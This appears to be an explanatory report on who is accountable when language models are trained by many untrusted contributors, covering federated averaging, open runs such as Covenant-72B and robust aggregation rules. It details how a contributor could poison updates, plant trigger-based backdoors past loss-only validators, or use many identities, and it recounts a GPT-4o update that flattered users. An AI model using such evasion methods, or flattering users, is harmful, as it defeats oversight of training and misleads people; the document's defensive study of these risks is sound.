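# Accountability for model behaviour when training is distributed across many untrusted contributors

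## How a model can be trained by people who do not trust each other

Usually, a single company trains a language model. It picks the data, owns or rents the computers, runs the training and puts its name on the result. When the model behaves badly, it is clear whom to ask, even if the company cannot explain what happened. Some models have no single trainer. Organisations with confidential records train a model together without sharing them. Volunteers lend their graphics cards to a training run over the internet. A chatbot's users supply conversations and ratings that shape its next version, and hobbyists combine models that strangers have published. These contributors may never meet, and a few may want to harm the project.

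A contributor is a person or organisation that supplies computation, data, ratings, updates or finished weights to a shared model. The coordinator decides how training is run, including the data, scoring and schedule. The releaser publishes the finished model under its own name. One company is often both coordinator and releaser, but a model can have a releaser and no coordinator.

### Weights, updates and averages

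A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every word that might come next. Training measures error with a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss, and training consists mostly of repeating this on new text. An update is the change to the weights that a contributor proposes after taking some number of these steps. A single habit of a model usually depends on a great many weights, and the weights include no record of where their values came from.

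When all the data sit in one place, one party can do this alone. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, dealt with data that sit on people's phones and are too private to collect. Their approach, federated learning, leaves the data where they are and sends the model to them. The algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. A central server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones, each phone trains its copy for a while on its own examples, and each returns the result. The server then takes an average in which a phone with more examples counts for more:

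$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ are the weights that contributor $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of examples that contributor holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples held by all contributors in the round. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round begins.

Suppose the model has only one weight, which now stands at 0.50, and three contributors take part.

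| Contributor | Examples | Share of total | Weight returned | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

The new weight is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.51. A and B pulled the weight in opposite directions, but this could happen without either of them cheating, because their data may differ, as two people's typing does. Researchers call this honest disagreement heterogeneity.

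Someone who later has only the 0.51 cannot recover the three numbers behind it, because infinitely many other triples have the same average. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the server does not need to store updates after applying them, or to know who sent them in order to average them. Discarding this information helps privacy, but it also removes the evidence needed to find out later where a behaviour came from.

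The averaging also depends on trust. If A wants the shared weight to be 0.90, A can return 4.50 instead of 0.60, and the sum comes out at exactly 0.90, so A has complete control of the result with only a tenth of the data. A could also return an honest 0.60 but claim 9,000 examples instead of 100. The new weight would then be about 0.59, and a server that never sees the data cannot check the claim. A contributor who may send anything, through malice or fault, is called a Byzantine contributor. Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with something less sensitive to what such a contributor sends.

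### Four routes into a shared model

In federated learning the contributor holds the data and nobody else sees them. Contributors can be organisations as well as phones. *Cortex-FL* (2026) presents a system for organisations that each control their own data and computers, in which no machine joins, computes, publishes or pays without its owner's approval, given case by case or through a standing policy. The survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes federations with no central server, in which devices combine one another's models directly. Each contributor chooses its examples, does the training and can alter the update before sending it. A coordinator, where there is one, controls the starting weights, the selection of participants and the averaging, but receives only numerical updates and not the data behind them.

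Open training runs over the internet mostly need contributors to supply computers. The text is typically public, and the coordinator assigns each of them a part of it. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days in 2021 to finish a run that would have taken a standard eight-processor server more than three months. Such runs have since grown by orders of magnitude. Two of the larger ones, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, whitelisted their participants. By contrast, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model trained in a permissionless run, which anybody with suitable hardware could join.

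Although the coordinator of such a run prescribes both the software and the data, each contributor controls the machine that uses them. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Agora*, a report on an open run by the company Pluralis Research, that once a node is in the network, the run's operator has no direct way to confirm that it is doing the work it joined to do.

People often call these runs decentralised, which is an overstatement. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use the word only for runs on community hardware with no central coordinator, and use "distributed" when a single organisation spreads its training over several data centres. They found no training protocol that had become fully decentralised, and warned that one that did might leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Avraham and colleagues say that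 their 2026 Pluralis run was not fully decentralised either, because it depended on particular machines belonging to the company. The company can therefore still be questioned about the run.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, often only thousands, to fit it to a task or a style of answering. In crowd-sourced fine-tuning, outsiders supply the examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, contributors submit whole conversations, so they can write both the questions and the answers. The makers of the chatbot Vicuna, for example, used conversations that people had shared on a site named ShareGPT. In the second, a provider hosts a chatbot and keeps the conversations, which is how the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M collections were made. Contributors then write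 only the prompts, and the hosted model writes the replies.

A person who only rates answers has even less control, because they choose the prompt and the rating but not the wording of the answer. Yet Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that one such user can change what a model asserts to everyone else. On this route the coordinator does the training and could in principle inspect every example, but harmful examples are hard to recognise. Furukawa and Oprea tested several filters against their own poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378, on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

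The last route needs no joint training. People publish finished weights, and others download them, fine-tune them, attach adapters (small sets of added weights, trained while the base model stays frozen) or merge several models into one by combining their weights. Merging resembles the averaging step above, and an early experiment by McMahan and colleagues suggests why it can work. They trained two small digit-recognition networks on 600 images each and averaged the weights. The average was useless if the networks had started from different random weights, but had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network if they had started from the same weights. Fine-tuned versions of one published model also share their starting weights.

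This route operates on a much larger scale than the others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and found that only 67% had a model card, the page that documents what a model is. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a snapshot with about 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from an original. Whoever publishes a model's weights controls how they are made, including the use of data that no one else may ever see, but has no say in what strangers then do with them.

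### Splitting the data or splitting the layers

Open training runs differ in what each contributor's computer holds. Under data parallelism, every contributor trains a complete copy of the model on a different portion of the data, and the run then combines the results. Federated averaging works this way, as did the Covenant-72B run. Pipeline parallelism divides the model between computers. A network processes its input layer by layer, so one computer can hold the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Intermediate values, called activations, pass forward along the chain to the last computer, which computes the loss, and gradients pass back along the chain.

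The Pluralis run is the clearest public example of the pipeline design. It trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 40 days. Its 330 contributor nodes joined and left throughout, and Avraham and colleagues count 669 joins and 607 departures. The model had seven stages, and several machines held copies of each. Contributors could hold only the middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and the last, and its machines did all the averaging between copies of a stage. Anyone could apply to contribute, but Pluralis controlled admission through a single service, the Authorizer, which admitted each node, could check that it was running unmodified software, and assigned it to a stage.

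No contributor to that run ever held the whole model. This matters for blame, because someone who has seen only a few middle layers cannot test the finished model's responses. The report also claims that no single party ever holds the whole model, but this is hard to reconcile with the company having machines in every stage and saving the copies from which newcomers started.

Splitting the layers also makes bad work harder to spot. With data parallelism, the coordinator can compare many updates and look for outliers. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a single pipeline has only one computer doing each stage, so there is nothing to compare its work with. The next computer has to use whatever it receives, and any error carries forward. Pluralis reduced the problem by keeping several copies of each stage, whose weights should stay close together. But each batch of text still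 passed through only one machine per stage, so there was no second set of activations to check that machine's output against.

### Three ways for a model to go wrong

The mildest failure is a model that performs worse in general. A broken graphics card or sabotage can cause it. Lu and colleagues showed that one malicious stage in a pipeline can prevent a language model from converging. This kind of damage is visible because it raises the loss, which everyone in a training run watches.

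Most of what people mean by a model's behaviour is its dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way in certain situations, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user. A contributor may plant a disposition on purpose. If it shows only when a secret trigger appears in the input, it is called a backdoor. The trigger can be a rare string of characters or a whole subject. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the trigger was the subject of AI, and the poisoned training data taught the model to voice a negative opinion of AI that the user had not asked for. Such an attacker wants the model to be good at everything else, because nobody would use a bad model. A low loss on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

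The remaining possibility is a disposition that nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the harm in combination. One change added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI was the only trainer and could see the whole process, yet its standard test results still looked good, and only some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The users who clicked thumbs-up on a pleasant answer were contributors in the sense used here, and they could have contributed to the harm without any of them doing anything wrong.

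### What accountability needs

Part of this difficulty is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person's actions must have a causal connection to the outcome, they must have been able to know and weigh the likely consequences, and they must have been free to act otherwise.

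These conditions determine who deserves blame, but blame alone does not help someone harmed by a model. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines them with the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea of accountability as a relation between two parties. One party has an enforceable duty to explain itself, and the other may question, judge and possibly punish it. The accountable party may be whoever can give the explanation or afford the compensation, even if someone else caused the harm.

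Together these ideas give four tests for any arrangement in which strangers train a model. The tracing test is whether anyone can show whose contribution produced the behaviour. In the worked example above, a server that kept only the 0.51 fails this test. The knowledge test is whether that contributor, the coordinator or the releaser knew, or could reasonably have found out, what would follow. The control test is whether the party, beyond helping to cause the outcome, had a practical way to prevent it, such as rejecting an update, testing the model or refusing to release it. The remedy test is whether someone can be made to answer for the outcome, someone can repair or withdraw the model, and those it harmed can get redress.

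An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. A contributor who plants a backdoor in a federated model has knowledge and control but may still be untraceable. A participant who held middle layers in the Pluralis run left membership records but could hardly have known how the finished model would behave. OpenAI took responsibility for interpreting its users' feedback, and it could also withdraw the faulty model because the model ran on servers the company controlled. It began restoring the earlier version three days after the faulty one had reached everyone, and finished in about 24 hours. Someone who has published weights for download can take down the file but cannot recall the copies that others have made.

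## Who decides what counts in an open training run

Covenant-72B is the most ambitious attempt so far to train a model without choosing who trains it. Lidin and colleagues reported on it in March 2026, after 70 or more contributors had trained its 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Covenant AI, the company behind it, did not vet the contributors, but the run still needed a way to decide, about every twenty minutes, whose work went into the model.

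A system called Gauntlet decided what counted in the Covenant-72B training run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), with a model of 1.2 billion weights. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) that pays participants in its own token, TAO. Bittensor consists of separate projects called subnets, each with an owner, and Covenant-72B was trained on Subnet 3.

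### One round of Covenant-72B

A contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which ruled out most volunteers. Covenant AI had tokenized the training text, split it into portions and put them online. Each contributor downloaded an assigned portion, which could overlap with other people's. They all started the round with the same weights, and each then trained alone for 30 steps, with 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, processing about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes.

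The resulting update had 72 billion numbers, far too many to send over an ordinary internet connection every round. So the contributor split it into blocks of 4,096, kept only the 64 largest changes in each block and rounded those to two bits each, which made the update more than 146 times smaller. The contributor held back the remainder and added 95% of it to the next round's update, so that small changes got through eventually. This makes a later audit harder, because the update for round 500, for example, included leftovers from earlier rounds that only the contributor had. An auditor could not reproduce that update from the round's text alone.

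Contributors uploaded their updates to online storage that all the others could read. A validator, the node that scores contributions and decides which to use, then tested some of them:

$$\text{LossScore} = L(w, D) - L(w + \beta u, D)$$

Here $w$ are the current weights, $u$ is the contributor's update, $D$ is a small random sample of the training text and $L$ is the loss. The factor $\beta$ shrinks the update before the test, because a single contributor's update is noisier than the average of many. If the loss on the sample is 2.400 without the update and 2.397 with it, the score is 0.003. If an update makes predictions worse, its score is negative.

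These scores were too erratic to use directly. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, Lidin and colleagues found that a contributor who did the same thing in two successive rounds could get very different scores. Contributors' rankings within a round were more reliable, and those who had processed more text tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore treats each test as a match between contributors, five at a time in that run, and uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to keep a running rating for each contributor.

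Public uploads also invite copying. Someone could wait for a good update to appear and submit it as their own. To catch this, the validator computes the loss score twice, on the text it assigned to that contributor and on text it did not. Whoever really trained on the assigned text should do better on it. A tally $\mu$ records the results:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}} - \text{LossScore}_{\text{random}}\big)$$

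The sign is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old results fade. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\mu$ starts at zero, ten passes in a row raise $\mu$ to 0.65. A copier passes about half the time by luck, so their $\mu$ stays near zero. The contributor's overall score is the rating multiplied by $\mu$, so copying earns almost nothing, however good the original was. Checks that need less compute cover more contributors. In the 2025 version, contributors lost a quarter of their $\mu$ if their upload was late, missing or malformed, or if their copy of the model had fallen out of sync.

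The validator then announced the highest scorers, at most 20 of them. Every participant downloaded those updates, rescaled them relative to their median size, and added the plain average to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{u}_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of selected contributors, $\hat{u}_k$ is the compressed and rescaled update from contributor $k$, and $\alpha$ was 1 for most of the run. Rescaling prevents the manipulation in the earlier one-weight example, where contributor A got the result it wanted by returning 4.50. Rescaling uses the median only for the size of the updates, whereas stricter aggregation rules take the median of the changes themselves or trim the extremes. A typical round had 24.4 active contributors. The validator selected 16.9 of them, so each supplied about 6% of the change. The exchange took 70 seconds on average.

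### What the loss score misses

Apart from the checks on punctuality and format, all of Gauntlet's checks depend on how well the model predicts web text. They are enough to catch broken hardware, idle contributors and crude sabotage, but they reveal very little about the model's dispositions. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one web passage in a million and the validator tests an update on 500 passages, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 0.05%. An attacker could do the assigned training honestly and add a small change that plants the backdoor. The update would probably pass the assigned-data check, because most of it would come from the assigned training.

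Gauntlet lets contributors adapt the training script because Lidin and colleagues wanted them to improve on the recipe, for instance by training on more text than it required. Other methods of checking distributed training try to confirm that a contributor performed exactly the prescribed computation. But Gauntlet's flexibility also lets contributors add any text they choose, and the validator never sees it.

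An unwelcome disposition can even improve the score. Web text includes abuse and falsehoods, so a model that predicts them well has a lower loss. A conscientious contributor who skipped the abusive passages would probably rank slightly lower.

In 2025, Lidin and colleagues acknowledged two remaining weaknesses in Gauntlet. A single huge update can do its damage before the sender's score falls, though rescaling largely prevents this. The scoring can also miss malicious behaviour that would only be caught by testing how the model behaves, which Gauntlet does not do.

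### What Covenant AI kept for itself

Contributors had no say over what the model was meant to learn. Covenant AI wrote the software and chose the training text. The main phase used about 1.09 trillion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. A short closing phase used 14.2 billion tokens of better material, more than a quarter of which was instructions. The company also adjusted training during the run. When fewer contributors than expected joined, it extended the schedule by holding the step size constant for 13,500 steps. When the loss levelled off at around step 110,000, it cut $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65.

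In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, one validator had more control than Bittensor's design suggests. The network allows several validators and combines their scores. Each validator puts up a stake of tokens, which it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. But the validator with the largest stake alone supplied the official copies of the model and the list of selected contributors. Anyone who ignored that list would fall out of sync with the official model and lose payments. Lidin and colleagues called the reliance on one validator a simplification that later versions could remove.

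All the updates passed through Cloudflare, a commercial storage provider, which at least helps with the tracing test. The uploads have reliable timestamps and belong to identities on a public blockchain, so anyone who saved them could show which identity sent each one. But these identities aren't tied to real names and can be transferred, so Lidin and colleagues give their count of 70 participants only as a minimum.

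The last stage of training most directly shapes how the model treats users, and Covenant AI carried it out offline, separately from the open run. It fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked tasks, little more than 1% of the total, to make Covenant-72B-Chat. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the chat model scored 64.7%, against 40.7% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. If Covenant-72B-Chat flatters people or refuses reasonable requests, the company is therefore the first place to look, whatever its legal role, because it chose the conversations, could test the result and released the weights. A backdoor from the open phase is a harder case because, although Covenant AI could still have declined to release the model, it may have had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

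### The fight over the network

Covenant AI's run depended on Bittensor, a network the company did not control. On 9 April 2026 Covenant announced that it was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of effectively controlling the three-person group that manages network upgrades. Dare also said that Steeves had suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. Steeves also co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

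Steeves denied most of this a day later, in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some holdings in Covenant's three subnets because they were not running. He did not respond to the claim about the three-person group. Neither man is a neutral witness. But by Steeves's account, the sales changed how many new tokens the subnets received, as any sale on Bittensor does. Someone with large enough holdings can therefore affect what contributors earn without having any official role in the project.

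Dare promised new projects elsewhere, but no later Covenant training run had surfaced by early December. Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 within days under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, which openly sides with Steeves, quotes him calling the old mechanism too limited because it forced everyone onto the same hardware. He said he had written that mechanism himself. At that point Dare still held the subnet's owner key, and Steeves was telling people not to buy its token. Bittensor's response to the exit included a way for owners to lock up their stake as a sign of commitment. TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* records one participant's worry that disgruntled contributors might use it to remove an owner.

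In Teutonic, contributors compete to replace the current best model, known as the king, rather than having their work averaged. A contributor trains the king in any way on any data and submits the complete result. The system compares the two models' losses on identical passages, and the challenger takes over if a statistical test shows a large enough improvement. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition that ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, with 2,163 duels and 203 changes of king. The best model averaged 62.28% over eleven benchmarks, compared with 57.55% for Covenant-72B, although it has only 8.6 billion weights. However, contributors chose their own training data, and nobody has documented checking it for benchmark questions.

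This makes tracing easier because each change of king comes from a single submission, so anyone who has kept the successive models can test them in order and find where a behaviour first appeared. But a winner controls the whole model until the next duel, whereas a selected contributor to Covenant-72B supplied about 6% of one step. The duel again tests only loss. The organisers controlled the text used to measure it, a mixture of twelve datasets that they adjusted during the competition and have not named. They also document no safety training. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, presents untrained starting weights for the subnet's next, much larger model, which has about 110 billion parameters.

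### Many identities and limited deposits

When anyone can join, one person can join many times, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In Gauntlet, the simplest version is to register twice and upload the same update under both identities. The assigned-data check is meant to prevent this, since each identity gets its own text. But the formula alone doesn't stop a contributor from training once on both portions and submitting the result twice, because both copies could do better on their assigned text than on random text.

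Lidin and colleagues also use payments to discourage contributors from splitting their machines across several registrations. Payments depend on the square of each registration's score above the lowest one. If someone registers ten machines separately and each scores 1 above the minimum, they earn a total weight of 10. If they pool the machines into one registration that scores 4 above the minimum, they earn 16. Pooling ten machines earns more when the combined registration's margin above the minimum is more than about 3.2 times that of each separate registration.

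Financial rewards influence contributors who want the money. A saboteur wants their updates included in the average, where every selected update has equal weight regardless of its score. Someone who controls ten of the 20 selected identities therefore supplies half of the change to the model, whereas a single identity supplies only a twentieth, even with an excellent score. Such an attack on Covenant-72B was limited mainly by the cost of the processors. Competition for places was not always a barrier, because an average of 16.9 contributors were selected per round, which means that many rounds did not fill all 20 places.

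Some networks require a deposit, which participants forfeit if they are caught cheating. In Gauntlet, as Lidin and colleagues describe it, the validators put up this deposit. A contributor who misbehaves loses its place in the average and its future payments, but can return under a new identity with a tally of zero. Requiring deposits from contributors as well would help against Sybil attacks, because ten identities would need ten deposits.

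It would do less against someone determined to plant a particular behaviour. Let $B$ be what the planted behaviour is worth to the attacker, $q$ the chance that it survives into the released model, $D$ the deposit, $p$ the chance of losing it, and $c$ the cost of taking part, less any payments received. The attack is worthwhile when

$$qB > pD + c$$

Better detection raises $p$, the chance that an attacker forfeits the deposit $D$, but the expected penalty can never exceed $D$. With a deposit of \$50,000, a prize worth \$2 million, a 5% chance of success and no other costs, the expected gain before forfeiture is \$100,000. The attacker therefore makes \$50,000 on average even if forfeiture is certain. A government or a fanatic may value the prize at far more than \$2 million. $p$ is also far below 1 when the validator checks only loss. A backdoor may be discovered months after the run, when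 the contributor has already withdrawn the deposit.

A deposit large enough to deter the most determined attacker would drive away honest contributors, who would have to put up the same sum and could lose it to a false alarm. A deposit in the network's own token also loses value in a crisis. TAO fell by 15% within two hours of Covenant AI's announcement, and a successful sabotage could cause a similar fall, reducing the attacker's penalty. A court can order damages far larger than any deposit, but only against a person it can identify.

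### How other projects divide control

Whitelisting gives up some openness to establish who is taking part. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights from the company Prime Intellect, trained on at most 14 nodes at a time. During the run, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could contribute only by renting processors the company had selected, through its own platform. They were therefore contributing money more than machines, and Prime Intellect knew which hardware was training the model.

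Psyche, the network behind the 40-billion-weight Consilience model, automates more of the administration. Nous Research, the company that built Psyche, describes in *Democratizing AI* a program on the Solana blockchain that keeps the list of participants and supplies the random numbers used to assign text to them. The company calls this program the coordinator, but in the sense used here the coordinator is Nous Research itself, because it designed the rules and picked the text. It also made a decision about the model's behaviour without the contributors when it chose to release a first version with no closing phase of training on selected material, on the grounds that such a phase might constrain the model's creativity.

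Psyche is meant to check contributors by giving two of them the same work and comparing the results. Honest results differ slightly because processors round numbers differently and the discrepancies build up over billions of operations, so the comparison has to allow for some difference. Too strict a limit would reject honest work, but a loose one would let attackers nudge the model a little in every round. Nous Research described practical verification as an open problem and said empirical study was still needed to determine how much influence such nudging could have.

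In the Pluralis run of July 2026, the company's Authorizer controlled who could join and how fast. Avraham and colleagues describe a monitor that recorded each node's processor use, bandwidth and gradient values. The company could therefore notice a node behaving oddly, even though it did not own most of the nodes.

A much smaller project, CrowdGPT, has published starting weights for a model that volunteers will train together. It generated the weights from a fixed random seed and published their checksums, so anyone can confirm that everybody starts from the same file. The *Crowd-v1* model card does not describe how the project will check what contributors do next. It also lists the model's size as both 502 million and 657,787,392 weights, and the listed file sizes fit the smaller figure.

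Marin is open about how it trains its models, but strangers do not supply the machines. Its largest model has 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and it began training in August 2026 on processors from the cloud company CoreWeave. The non-profit-style lab Open Athena, which employs Marin's ten full-time staff, publishes before the run the design, the data and the loss it expects.

 

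In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) objects to enormous author lists that make it hard to tell who did what, and credits people by name. Larry Dial led the model design and training recipe, and Will Held was responsible for much of the data and the evaluations. Someone who finds strange behaviour in the finished model will therefore know whom to ask about its training data. Publishing the expected loss also makes broken hardware or crude sabotage easier to notice.

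| Project | Weights | Who supplies the computation | Main check on their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants, on machines the company selected | Selection in advance |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | Comparing repeated work, not yet practical |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with eight B200 processors | Loss score from a validator |
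| Pluralis run | 8.6 billion | Anyone the Authorizer admitted | Software check and monitoring |
| Crowd-v1 | 0.5 or 0.66 billion | Volunteers | Checksums for the starting weights only |
| Marin | 535 billion | The project itself | Named staff and public records |

### How large these runs are

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token. By that rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and Marin's planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴, five times as many. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest internet runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models of the time had needed. Covenant-72B falls within that range. In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Clark wrote that the model would have pleased users in 2023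 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

The gap between training runs over the internet and frontier runs may narrow, but Epoch AI thought internet runs were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It estimated that they had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown about fivefold a year. The two would meet in five and a half years if both trends held, which Epoch AI did not expect. Based on the largest volunteer computing project and the hardware behind Bitcoin, it estimated that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Adding contributors also makes training less efficient. With one widely used method, going from one node to eight has the same effect as training with a third less computation.

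Epoch AI did not expect problems of trust to stop these runs from growing. Covenant-72B supports that view as far as loss is concerned, since unvetted contributors produced a model about as good as LLaMA-2-70B. With further growth, projects whose checks do not cover behaviour would have more capable models. Governments would also find these projects harder to supervise because, as Epoch AI points out, many proposals for regulating AI rely on training taking place in a few large data centres.

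## What robust aggregation guarantees

In each round of Covenant-72B, the participants took a plain average of the updates Gauntlet had picked, so a harmful update that passed Gauntlet's tests counted as much as any other. Since 2017, researchers in Byzantine machine learning have looked for aggregation rules that limit the damage from such an update, even if nobody finds out who sent it. Many of their results are theorems with stated assumptions, so we can say quite precisely what a coordinator gains by using one of these rules.

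### Why one update can move a plain average anywhere

In the earlier example of federated averaging, contributor A dictated the result by returning 4.50. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine contributor can do the same to any weighted average. Suppose the server multiplies each update $V_i$ by a fixed factor $\lambda_i$, other than zero, and adds up the results. If contributor $n$ wants the outcome to be $U$, they send

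$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

When the server multiplies the attacker's update by its weight $\lambda_n$ and adds it to the rest, everyone else's updates cancel out and only $U$ remains. The proof assumes the attacker sees the other updates first, but an attacker who can't see them can still send an update so large that the others barely affect the sum.

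Suppose a model has one weight and five contributors. Four are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, while the fifth sends −10. The four honest values average 1.0, but all five average −1.2, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and clipping

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. Here it is 1.0, however extreme the attacker's number.

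For the trimmed mean, the coordinator chooses $f$, the number of Byzantine contributors the rule should withstand. For each weight, the server then drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $f = 1$, it drops −10 and the honest 1.1, and the remaining values average 0.97. Whatever the fifth contributor sends, the result stays between 0.97 and 1.03.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. It treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and gives it a score:

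$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

$N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates nearest to update $i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. In the example, each update's score depends on its two nearest neighbours, so an update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and an update of −10 scores about 240.

Krum scores each update by its squared distances to only its nearest neighbours, because attackers can work together. Suppose five honest contributors send 1, one attacker sends −65 and another sends −10. The average of all seven is −10, and the average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the updates. A rule that picked the update with the smallest total would therefore pick the second attacker's. Under Krum, with $f = 2$ and three neighbours each, the honest updates score 0 and −10 scores 363, so an honest update is chosen. A common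 variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

These rules differ in how easily an investigator can trace a training step to its source. Every step taken with Krum comes from one contributor. The median is taken separately for each weight, so a billion-weight update can combine values from all the contributors and may not resemble any update they sent.

Clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can pull. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed a version that starts from the previous round's result $v$:

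$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

The server counts an update $x_i$ in full if it is within a distance $\tau$ of $v$. Otherwise, it scales the difference $x_i - v$ down to length $\tau$. If $v$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.3, the server treats the attacker's −10 as 0.6, and the result is 0.92.

| Rule | Result (honest average 1.0) |
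|---|---|
| Plain mean | −1.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, $f = 1$ | 0.97 |
| Krum, $f = 1$ | 1.0 |
| Clipping, $v = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.3$ | 0.92 |

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all need to compare individual updates, which is a problem if the system hides them to protect contributors' privacy.

### Small pushes over many rounds

Honest updates are noisy because each contributor computes them on a small random batch of data, so a clever attacker would hide a small push in that noise rather than send −10. The push may be harmless in one round but can do a lot of damage over thousands. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that uses only the current round's updates leaves an error that further training cannot remove. This applies to the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, even when all the honest contributors draw on the same data.

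Their remedy is for each contributor to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, in place of the latest gradient:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}$$

Here $g_{i,t}$ is contributor $i$'s gradient in round $t$, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how long old gradients count. The server then clips and averages the $m_{i,t}$. Averaging over rounds cancels most of the random noise but not a steady push. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker adds 0.3 every round, which is too small a shift to notice in a single round. With $\beta = 0.99$, the standard deviation of the honest running averages falls to about 0.07, so the attacker's average is more than four standard deviations from the honest mean. This calculation assumes that the true gradient changes slowly.

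Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, usually with five attackers among the 25 contributors. Against the attacks designed to hide in the noise, clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

The method works only if the set of malicious contributors stays the same throughout training. If the attackers can change from round to round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification. Keeping that set fixed is hard in a permissionless run, where someone can come back under a new identity.

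### The formal guarantee

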